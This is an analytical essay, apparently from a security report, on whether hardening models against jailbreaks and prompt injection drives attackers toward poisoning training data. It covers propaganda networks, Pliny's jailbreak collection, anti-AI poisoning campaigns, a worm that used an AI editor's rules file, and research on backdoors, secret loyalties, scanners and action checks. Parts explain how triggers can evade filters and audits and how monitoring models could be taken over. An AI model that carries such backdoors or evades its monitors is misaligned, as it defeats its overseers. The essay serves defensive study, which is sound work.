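A defence that learns from attacks can increase both prompt attacks and poisoning. Suppose a better classifier halves the success rate of jailbreaks and jailbreakers respond by trying twice as often. The developer then collects more material from hostile users, which gives attackers more chances to poison the next version. The stronger defence would have caused the extra poisoning even though no attackers had switched away from prompts.

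The effect depends on the kind of defence. Retraining a model on captured attacks gives attackers a way to reach its training data, while a model that ignores injected instructions removes one. Many developers use both defences, so the net effect could go either way. To test whether attackers are switching from prompt attacks to poisoning, researchers would have to count attacks on detectors and recorded runs separately from other poisoning. Otherwise, they might mistake an increase in those attacks for a switch.

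Attackers would also find this kind of poisoning easier to take up than planting text for pretraining. Poisoning a detector takes the same skills as jailbreaking and is done through the same chat window, so by Cornish and Clarke's standard it is much more like jailbreaking than planting text is. Rapid response is meant to be quick, so attackers might learn within days or weeks whether the poisoning had worked, instead of waiting a year for a new model.

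The benefit of this attack is less obvious. The attacker must already have a working jailbreak, and somebody who wants one forbidden answer can simply use it. Poisoning the detector helps only attackers who expect to need access again after the developer has fixed the original weakness, such as a group that sells jailbreaks. Faster repairs make an ordinary jailbreak less valuable to them, so they gain more from a lasting way past the detector. This is the clearest reason in any of these experiments for a jailbreaker to start poisoning data.

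## What attackers have been seen to do

Journalists and researchers have described several real campaigns as data poisoning. For a case to support the displacement claim, hostile text must have entered a training set and changed the model trained on it, and the attacker must have chosen this method because prompt attacks had become harder. None of the best-known cases meets all three conditions. In most of them, the text reached the model through a web search.

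### The Pravda network

The largest suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that its 150 sites copy all their material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and other sources. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but The Decoder noted that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people.

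A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the stories 33 per cent of the time. They also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

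Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, several times each, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support the claim. Nearly all the citations came in answers to questions about obscure details that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers attribute the citations to "data voids", topics that reputable outlets have covered so little that a search returns whatever else exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for including in its count some answers that had identified the claim as disinformation.

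Two audits in 2026 again produced different figures. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims made by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because mainstream outlets hardly covered them (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026).

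| Audit | Models or chatbots | Subject of the questions | Answers repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | false stories spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | a mix of widely debunked and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | claims by one sanctioned outlet | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | claims with little or no mainstream coverage | about 70% |

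The choice of questions and the way each group counted probably explain much of this spread. GDI also counted answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. By its figures, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 per cent of all answers and Mistral in about 34 per cent. Ordinary users would see such answers much less often, because the researchers picked questions that were likely to produce them.

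All this is evidence about retrieval. One of GDI's questions was about a village that Russia claimed to have captured in July 2026. Mistral sometimes answered that Russia held it "as of August 2026", and a claim that recent can only have come from a search. GDI also tried blocking 191 known sites from Claude's searches. The sites almost disappeared from the results, but the number of answers agreeing with the claims hardly changed (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other), perhaps because other sites had repeated the claims.

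A data void doesn't rule out manipulation. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target such gaps on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does this, because its sites copy pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered the subject. The propagandist is poisoning a search index whether or not the gaps are targeted on purpose.

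### Propaganda in training data

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl, a web archive used to build training sets, by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, FineWeb's filters kept 8.7 per cent of ordinary crawled pages, or roughly 31 per cent of the English ones. At that rate about 12,000 of the Pravda pages would survive, or fewer if the filters recognised them as copies. That is far more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor that produces gibberish, but the Pravda pages have no trigger, so they compete with everything else about Ukraine in the corpus. A developer can also exclude the whole network by domain name, as the makers of *TildeOpen LLM* did.

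DFRLab could not test whether Pravda had changed a model because it used Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. It tested older propaganda instead, giving the model the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The model completed the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times.

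This is good evidence that state propaganda entered the training data of a major model. But RT published the article within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, almost certainly for human readers. DFRLab also tested the model before post-training, and completing a text from its first sentence doesn't show that a model would make the same claims when a user asks about Ukraine.

The same test failed on pages from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of them. DFRLab concludes that pages in the archive don't necessarily end up in the training data. That is true in general, but this test can't show that these pages were left out. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so thousands of different pages could influence a model that can't reproduce any of them.

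Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that distributes state media, made a more basic mistake, if training data was its target. Its article pages load their text only when a browser runs the code on the page, so Common Crawl had stored the pages without the articles. Press releases on the same sites did not have this problem, and the model could reproduce one of them.

Leaked plans give the most direct evidence of intent. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) examines 73 files that appear to come from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions. One plan describes 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and a target of "training" six AI platforms a month on edited articles. Another proposes a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia that accuses a leading politician of invented crimes, less than two months before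 the country's election in June 2026.

Both timetables suit search, where a new page can affect answers within days. A page written in April would have had almost no chance of getting into a finished model through pretraining by June. The agency may use "train" loosely, or to impress its clients. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

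These operators seem to be moving beyond social media. Baker and Bengani describe an expansion beyond false stories on social platforms, and Carl Miller, who co-wrote the Demos study, sees influence operations moving from social networks to AI services. The operators never depended on jailbreaks or prompt injection, so defences against those attacks gave them no reason to change their methods.

### Jailbreaks posted on GitHub

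Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, looks more like someone the displacement claim might describe. Pliny's collection on GitHub, a code-sharing site, has jailbreaks for more than 25 models. In January 2025, a short request mentioning Pliny's work got DeepSeek's R1 model to drop its restrictions, even with web search turned off. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) named the attack "Basilisk Venom" and called it a confirmed case of data poisoning. They said DeepSeek had trained on the GitHub collection and the model had learned to link Pliny's name with unrestricted answers.

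This is plausible, because developers do train on public code repositories, and without a search tool the model's knowledge of Pliny must have come from training. But Figueroa and Pliny infer the rest from the model's behaviour. They do not show that the collection was in DeepSeek's training data or report how often the request worked. The model may have learned who Pliny was from news articles and social media, then complied with the request. One check would be to make the same request with an invented jailbreaker's name. If that worked just as well, the collection would not explain the result.

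Even if DeepSeek did train on the collection, Pliny was probably not switching from prompt attacks to poisoning. Pliny still had working prompts for many models and had published them for people to use. Posting them may have contaminated a training set as a side effect.

Around the same time, Pliny used an 11-word request to make Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max produce obscene song lyrics. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that some observers called this training-data poisoning too. But Pliny had said that the request made the model's search tool fetch text Pliny had put online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified it as indirect prompt injection.

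The same author used similar text in both cases, and the search route was clearly more practical. It worked as soon as the model was released, whereas nobody has shown that the text changed DeepSeek's weights. Kevin Breen of Immersive Labs told The Stack that outside sources a model fetches would be much easier to poison than the training sets of Google or OpenAI.

### The campaign against AI

In January 2026, Futurism reported the launch of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate errors to spoil training data. Its stated purpose is to sabotage AI models, and a source told The Register that its members work for major American AI companies. Since they want to damage the models themselves, runtime defences probably had little to do with their choice of method.

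The campaign is small compared with other forms of resistance. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 posts that discussed a specific action or tool against AI among 931,640 Reddit posts. Only 151 of these, or 4.6 per cent, concerned data poisoning. Far more discussed tools that alter images so that models cannot easily learn from them. Many website owners withhold their data, and by July 2025 more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts on the Reddit forum devoted to it.

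Common Crawl stored only 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own address in the first half of 2026. It could hold more of the service's output, because other website owners can pass that output to crawlers under their own addresses. Searching for copies of a known document would not find it, because the service writes new text for every request. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any of this text had changed a model.

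A second group, the Reddit forum r/poisonai, posts absurd falsehoods for models to absorb. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports that the forum began in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers by June. That month the search engine DuckDuckGo gave users an AI answer saying that the American president had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a fabricated news article connected with the forum, and that DuckDuckGo soon fixed the result. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) notes that the service runs on models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. The false story dated the death to earlier the same month, so the answer must have come from the search results, which makes the best-known success of a campaign to poison training data a case of retrieval poisoning.

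The people involved in this campaign say they object to AI itself, and nothing suggests that they had been writing jailbreaks before. The timing could still be mistaken for displacement, because developers strengthened their defences against jailbreaks during 2025 and organised poisoning became more visible in January 2026.

### Cheaper places for blocked attackers to go

A jailbreaker's obvious alternative is an open-weight model. By a rough estimate, the best one was about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026. It will already be able to handle many requests, and for the others the jailbreaker can wait for the next release. The jailbreaker in the earlier example valued an answer at $100 today, with the value halving for each month of delay, so an answer in three months would be worth $12.50. Poisoning was worth far less than a cent to that jailbreaker, before subtracting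 its $6,000 cost.

The persuader can use retrieval poisoning, which takes very little work. In a blog post titled "Poisoning AI Training Data", the security expert Bruce Schneier describes how a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page ranking technology reporters at eating hot dogs, with the journalist first. Leading chatbots were repeating the ranking in less than 24 hours. No developer trains and releases a model that quickly, so despite the post's title, the chatbots must have retrieved the page rather than trained on it. By contrast, planting 250 documents in training data through comment sections would take attempts on roughly 6,300 pages and perhaps a year of waiting.

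404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of a biohacking forum accuse sellers of peptides and hormone treatments of flooding it with posts for chatbots to find. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* covers research that found a short passage in a single comment could fairly consistently make AI agents produce spam or scam content. Computerworld's *Companies are using ‘Summarize with AI’ to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) describes a related trick, which Microsoft calls "AI recommendation poisoning", in which a button on a web page hides a manipulative prompt. Despite its name, this is also a runtime attack.

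Hijackers have an alternative in the software that coding agents work with. Programmers build on packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries, and criminals have long hidden malicious code in them. The Miasma worm of June 2026 extended this to the settings of coding tools. NSFOCUS's *Miasma Worm Attacked Microsoft GitHub*, an account by a security company, attributes it to a group called TeamPCP and describes three waves in five days:

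1. On 1 June the attackers put malicious code into 32 packages published under a Red Hat name. The code ran when a programmer installed one of them.
2. On 3 June they hit 57 more packages, using a different installation step that most security tools did not check.
3. By 5 June they were skipping the packages and adding files directly to source-code repositories, so that the code ran when a programmer merely opened the project.

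The code stole passwords and access keys, which the worm used to spread to more repositories. On 5 June GitHub's automated system disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within 105 seconds. NSFOCUS counts more than 470 affected packages at over 100 organisations.

The third wave targeted four development tools, and only one of the routes relied on prompt injection. In Cursor, an AI code editor, the attackers used a file of project rules to get the agent to run the malicious program. In Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the editor VS Code, a configuration file started the program automatically, without any need to influence a language model, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have closed those three routes.

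TeamPCP had been attacking software packages since at least September 2025, so it was using ordinary malware before it targeted coding agents. Still, the worm shows how quickly such a group can change its method to a similar one. TeamPCP did this twice within a week, the first time to a method that most security tools missed. A move to poisoning training data would have been far slower.

Attacks like this could also make poisoning easier later. The worm collected keys to cloud storage, where companies may keep their private training data, and one of the disabled repositories was for fine-tuning language models. NSFOCUS reports no tampering with training data.

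### What threat reports can show

AI developers publish reports on how criminals and governments misuse their models. Alyukov and colleagues, citing Google and OpenAI, list the routine uses as adapting malware, looking for vulnerabilities, writing phishing messages and translating. InternetUA reports that OpenAI has blocked accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar, which used ChatGPT to write material for influence campaigns. In all these cases the attackers use the model as a tool. Some of the tasks, such as translation, don't need a jailbreak, so better runtime defences would hardly affect the people doing them.

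These reports can show that ordinary misuse is common, but they are poor evidence of how rare poisoning is. A developer can see the prompts and answers of the accounts that use its models. Somebody who plants text on other people's websites doesn't need an account, so the developer would have to find the text among billions of crawled pages or notice its effect on the finished model.

Public databases of incidents have a similar bias towards attacks that produce something odd for users to see. It is easy to spot a model's claim that a president died of rabies, but harder to notice a coding agent downloading a malicious program once at one company. An investigator who did find the program might reasonably blame a bad package.

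### How to read the silence

There is no publicly confirmed case of a criminal or a government using poisoned training data to plant a working backdoor in a leading model. There are several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should expect to find |
|---|---|
| Few attackers try | Leaked plans and seized messages are mostly about other methods, and searches of public corpora find little planted text |
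| Attackers try and fail | Planted text turns up in crawls, but models trained on it behave normally |
| Backdoors work and nobody notices | People discover them by accident, mainly in open models, and agents sometimes do harm with no hostile instruction in their context |
| Victims notice and keep quiet | Cases come out years later through leaks or lawsuits, or all at once when a law requires disclosure |

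The little evidence that exists best fits the first two explanations. The leaked Russian plans focus on websites, search results and social media. Common Crawl contains tiny amounts of Poison Fountain's output, with no known effect.

However, the visible cases are a skewed sample. Pliny, r/poisonai and the developer of Poison Fountain all announced what they were doing because they wanted people to know. An intelligence service with a working backdoor would want to keep it secret. Even prompt injection, which is much easier to detect than poisoning, has few public incidents relative to how much practitioners worry about it.

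The absence of confirmed cases is reasonable evidence against widespread poisoning, provided people would notice a fair share of it, but almost no evidence against a handful of cases. As a rough calculation, suppose that each successful backdoor has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, independently of the others. If there were five, the chance of hearing about none would be 59 per cent, and there would have to be 22 before that chance fell below 10 per cent. If each had only a 1 per cent chance of becoming public, it would take about 230.

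Criminals who want many victims are more likely to be noticed, as Herley argued about scalable attacks in general, so the lack of reported poisoning attacks is the strongest evidence that this kind isn't happening. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that responds to one company's file paths, since perhaps only that company's employees would ever trigger it.

A switch from prompt attacks to poisoning would take time to show up. An attacker who gave up on prompt attacks in mid-2025 and began planting text for models to train on would have had to wait for a crawl, a training run and a release, so the first affected models might have appeared in the second half of 2026. Discovery would take longer still. If attackers are switching, confirmed cases should start to rise from about 2027, and many of those responsible should be people who used to rely on prompt attacks. If propagandists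 and opponents of AI were behind most of the increase, that would point to another explanation.

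## Tests of defences and what each one covers

Developers can try to keep poison out of the training data, remove its effects through further training, look for it in the finished model or limit the damage it does, even if they don't know whether anyone has poisoned the model. Some defences against prompt attacks also help in at least one of these ways. The more prompt defences also protect against poisoning, the less attackers should turn to poisoning when those defences get stronger.

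### Filtering the training data

Removing poison takes the least effort before training. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage political violence that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate random samples of 100 training conversations. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the worst rating was. These samples are very small and the poison was blatant, but one correctly flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

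Poison in a web corpus would be far rarer, so false alarms matter more. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen data for suspicious themes, and it wrongly flagged 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset. At that rate, screening a corpus of 443 million documents would discard about 35 million harmless ones. Banerjee and Aarne consider many filters impractical at scale for this reason. But developers already discard more than that for poor quality, so the loss might be bearable if the filter reliably caught the poison.

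Draganov and colleagues designed an attack to show that filtering training data might not stop poisoning. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain target, such as Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer in which they could detect the target, which left bland replies to questions such as what an API is. Other models trained on these replies still acquired the preference. Filters that had caught every example of a standard backdoor caught less than 6 per cent of these replies.

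Knowing about the attack hardly helped defenders. GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80 per cent of its answers to questions about its favourites when a random tenth of the data was removed. The figure was still 64 per cent after a judge with a full description of the attack filtered the data, and 60 per cent after another model paraphrased every reply. However, the main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned replies, and the attack's success depended on their proportion in the data rather than their number. The method therefore suits someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset much better than someone who posts comments on the web.

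Developers can also filter training data for dangerous knowledge rather than for poison. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses from pretraining data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, with no loss of general ability. This defence covers both jailbreaks and backdoors, because a model that never learned how to make a pathogen can't explain how to do it. However, an agent that can search the web might find the missing information.

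### Tracking where text came from

Graf and colleagues proposed three changes to how developers process web pages, but did not test them. Comment-aware extraction would remove readers' comments or filter them separately from the main article. Provenance filtering would give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Comparing successive copies of a page would reveal new comments, which the developer could treat as riskier.

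The first could defeat a whole comment campaign, but it would also remove useful discussions and do nothing about attackers who publish on their own sites.

Official guidance concentrates on protecting data after it has been collected. *AI Data Security* (2025), from American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies, recommends recording where data came from and using checksums and digital signatures, which can reveal that an intruder has altered a stored dataset. These measures don't help if the text was already poisoned when the crawler copied it, because a signature shows only that nobody has changed it since.

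In a blog post that preceded the report with Aarne, Banerjee suggests also using a complete record to run the whole training set back through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. The poisoned examples contain the trigger, so this could reveal both the backdoor and what sets it off. Checking pretraining data this way would take at least about a third of the computation used in training. Post-training datasets are much smaller, so checking them would take far less.

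### Training the poison away

Clean post-training removed most of the planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but it left Hu and colleagues' ordinary-text backdoor almost intact. Developers may therefore need training designed to remove backdoors, which is difficult when they don't know the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, edits a model's weights to remove a backdoor, but assumes the defender already knows the trigger.

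Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found a possible way round this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They studied six models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights and eight planted backdoors, which did things like switch the output to French or capital letters. Brief training on about 84 million tokens of clean text had no effect on the backdoors. The researchers then put one of the triggers into 1 per cent of that text, followed by a normal continuation, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger.

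Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the switch to German also removed the switch to French. A defender could therefore plant a backdoor, train it out and hope that any unknown ones go too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tried this against three unknown backdoors at once, including ones triggered by writing style or sentence structure, and greatly reduced the success rates of all three. With a related method, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) cut average success rates to 3 to 6 per cent in three models with 7 billion to 8 billion weights.

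In Bouger and colleagues' tests, two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence still worked almost every time after the researchers had removed backdoors of other kinds. This exception matters for hijackers because the payload in Hu and colleagues' agents, an exact command, is more like a fixed sentence than a change of language and might resist this treatment too.

### Scanning a finished model

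In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the payload. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the discovery that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write freely under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples.
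2. It collects strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers much more alike, or at least doubles the share of generated code with security flaws.

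The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off a backdoor.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and five of the six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The table compares the scanner with two earlier ones on fixed-output backdoors.

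| Model | Poisoned versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could be as high as 20 per cent. Even 1 per cent would be a nuisance on a public model site. At that rate, if 100 of 100,000 models had backdoors, the scanner would find about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. False alarms were a problem for another scanner, described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which labelled clean models suspicious. During development, a harmless tutorial on text encoding triggered it.

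Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a developer's service. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fixed triggers, and warn that an attacker could use one that depends on context or train the model to ignore partial triggers. They also assumed that the attacker had used fine-tuning. Poison in a pretraining corpus is mixed with far more text, and the model may memorise it less strongly. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

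*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the premise that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training data. It found only weak evidence of this in a model with a backdoor triggered by enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The paper's own detector trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then differ most on prompts close to the trigger, because the clean model had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour.

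The researchers ranked 518 topics by this difference for each of eight backdoored models. The detector scored between 0.30 and 0.74, where 1 is a perfect top ten and a random order scores about 0.02. These rankings give an investigator a useful lead, provided the test prompts include something close to the trigger. The researchers had added a few such topics by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

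How well other methods work depends on the setting. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights of a very small model in all six designs, or in four of the six with a different reference for comparison. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post on triggers defined by meaning, reports success with toy backdoors but failure in more realistic settings.

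Questioning a model is a poor way to find hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's models encouraged violence in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the conditions. None of the five questioning techniques tested exposed this unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, and even then the best success rate was 17 per cent.

### Classifiers and checks on actions

An input classifier might catch a trigger made of random characters, but there is little unusual to detect when the trigger is a normal file path. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift in research from odd-looking triggers to ones that blend into legitimate text.

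Output classifiers should also block forbidden answers from a backdoored model, because they don't need to recognise the trigger. This is an inference, since Anthropic tested its classifiers against jailbreaks rather than backdoors. The classifiers would help less if the attacker had also poisoned them, or if they were copies of the same backdoored model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) warns that an attacker could use a hidden password to take over monitoring models.

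A malicious agent may do harm through its actions without producing any forbidden text. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that scanning models or filtering prompts cannot prevent all such harm. A scan misses instructions added to an agent's memory after release, and a prompt filter can miss a backdoor in the weights. Matsuoka therefore favours controls outside the model that restrict which actions the agent may take, because an agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, whatever made it try.

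A rule that allows connections only to approved addresses would stop the malicious download in Hu and colleagues' experiment. It would also stop the same download if a prompt injection triggered it.

Where fixed rules are too strict, developers can watch for suspicious behaviour. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested detectors trained on records of agents' actions, including activity in the core of the operating system. The attacks came through tampered tools. With false alarms limited to 5 per cent, three detectors caught 92 to 99 per cent of 731 malicious sessions. A scanner that read only the tools' descriptions caught 16 per cent and had a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent. A backdoored model that took the same actions should leave similar records, but the test covered only runtime attacks.

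*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) studied agents that looked up stored information and emailed it to a team. Stealing the information by email involved the same operations, with only the recipient's address changed. A useful check therefore has to consider where the data is going as well as what kind of action the agent takes.

Checks on actions also miss harm hidden in permitted work. A coding agent is supposed to write code, so a backdoor that makes it add a subtle security flaw breaks no rule about files or connections. Catching the flaw takes a reviewer or a program that tests the code.

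### What each defence covers

The table combines these results with the earlier experiments. "Partly" means that the defence works against some versions of the attack.

| Defence | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Rare-trigger backdoor | Ordinary-trigger backdoor | Slanted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | only by removing dangerous knowledge | no | partly | weakly | weakly |
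| Comment-aware extraction | no | no | if planted in comments (untested) | if planted in comments (untested) | if planted in comments (untested) |
| Clean post-training | partly | partly | depends on payload | depends on payload | partly |
| Planting and removing a known backdoor | no | no | often | partly | unknown |
| Scanning the finished model | no | no | often | weakly | no |
| Input classifier | mostly | partly | partly | weakly | no |
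| Output classifier | mostly | weakly | if the output is forbidden | if the output is forbidden | no |
| Limits and checks on actions | if the harm needs an action | mostly | if the harm needs a forbidden action | if the harm needs a forbidden action | no |

Coverage is weakest in the last column, because a model that prefers one aircraft maker to another writes ordinary sentences and takes no suspicious action. Banerjee is not very worried about political bias, because it appears consistently and evaluators can find it by asking many political questions. Draganov and colleagues' results partly support this. Direct questioning raised suspicion about the pro-Reagan model every time, but also about a clean model 30 per cent of the time, and it worked much less well when the preference needed a trigger. An evaluator also has to think of the right subject, which is easier for a famous president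 than for one of thousands of products.

### How shared defences affect switching

The hijacker in the earlier example could earn $10,000 before costs from either method. Ten thousand prompt injections cost $1,000, and poisoning cost $6,000. Suppose a defence blocks a share r of the injections that would have succeeded and a share q of the backdoor attacks. The profits are then

injection: $10,000 × (1 − r) − $1,000

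poisoning: $10,000 × (1 − q) − $6,000

Poisoning is the better choice only if r exceeds q by more than 0.5, and it is profitable only if q is below 0.4. The table shows how these conditions apply to three defences that each block 80 per cent of injections.

| Defence | Backdoor attacks blocked | Profit from injection | Profit from poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that recognises injected instructions | 0% | $1,000 | $4,000 |
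| Action check that a backdoor can often avoid | 25% | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Action check that works equally well on both | 80% | $1,000 | −$4,000 |

The first two defences would make the hijacker switch to poisoning, but the third would not. If a defence blocks both attacks equally, injection remains $5,000 more profitable than poisoning however strong the defence is, and poisoning becomes unprofitable first because it costs more to set up. Whether runtime hardening pushes attackers towards poisoning therefore depends less on its strength than on how unevenly it covers the two attacks.

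An attacker who knew about the action check would look for a payload it allows, such as insecure code, and that would lower q. Researchers could measure how uneven a defence is by running injections and backdoors with the same payload against the same agent.

### Dividing the effort

Forethought, a research organisation, argues for working on poisoning early. It worries mainly about secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in a model to serve a particular person or group. If AI systems did most AI research, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors, and the person or group it served might eventually seize power. Forethought accepts that this would require AI much more capable than the models of January 2026, when it published its note.

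It gives three reasons not to wait. Researchers need time to improve their defences by testing them against attacks. Their experiments could show when catastrophic attacks will become feasible. They could also show which security measures companies need to start building now, such as a tamper-proof record of all training data.

Forethought would divide research according to how secure AI companies might be:

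| Plan | Security measures | Share of research |
|---|---|---|
| A | audits, protection against swapping models, and a record of all training data | about 40% |
| B | audits and protection against swapping models | about 55% |
| C | audits only | about 5% |

Plan B gets the most attention because Forethought thinks it is the most likely if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Forethought suspects Plan C is the current situation. Plan C gets little attention because an attacker could simply replace the model with a disloyal one, which machine-learning research can't prevent.

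Forethought believed that audits based on questioning could probably already catch a secret loyalty. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger's auditors, who did not know whom the loyalty served, failed to find one. That loyalty was much narrower than the kind Forethought fears most, but the result suggests that defences may need more time than Forethought assumed.

Evidence of harm supports spending first on attacks seen every day. Practitioners rank prompt injection first, and the Miasma worm affected more than 100 organisations by ordinary means. Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that progressed from a dormant implant to widespread destruction. Banerjee, who wants more protection for training data, knows of no pretraining attack that instilled a meaningful political bias. The working backdoor Banerjee cites was an accident. Jailbreaks that Pliny had posted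 publicly apparently taught xAI's Grok 4 to drop its safeguards. Spending on runtime defences also brings quicker feedback, because developers can see whether attacks decrease.

Defences against prompt attacks and against poisoning compete for less money than it seems, because some measures help with both. Limits on agents' actions are worth paying for because of prompt injection alone, and they also reduce the damage from many backdoors. The case for funding filters that only recognise hostile prompts is weaker, since they do not reduce what attackers gain from poisoning.

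Recording training data is harder to justify by present losses, but it is the hardest measure to postpone. A developer can add an action check to an existing agent after an attack, but if the developer kept no reliable record of a model's training data, nobody can fully reconstruct one after discovering a backdoor.
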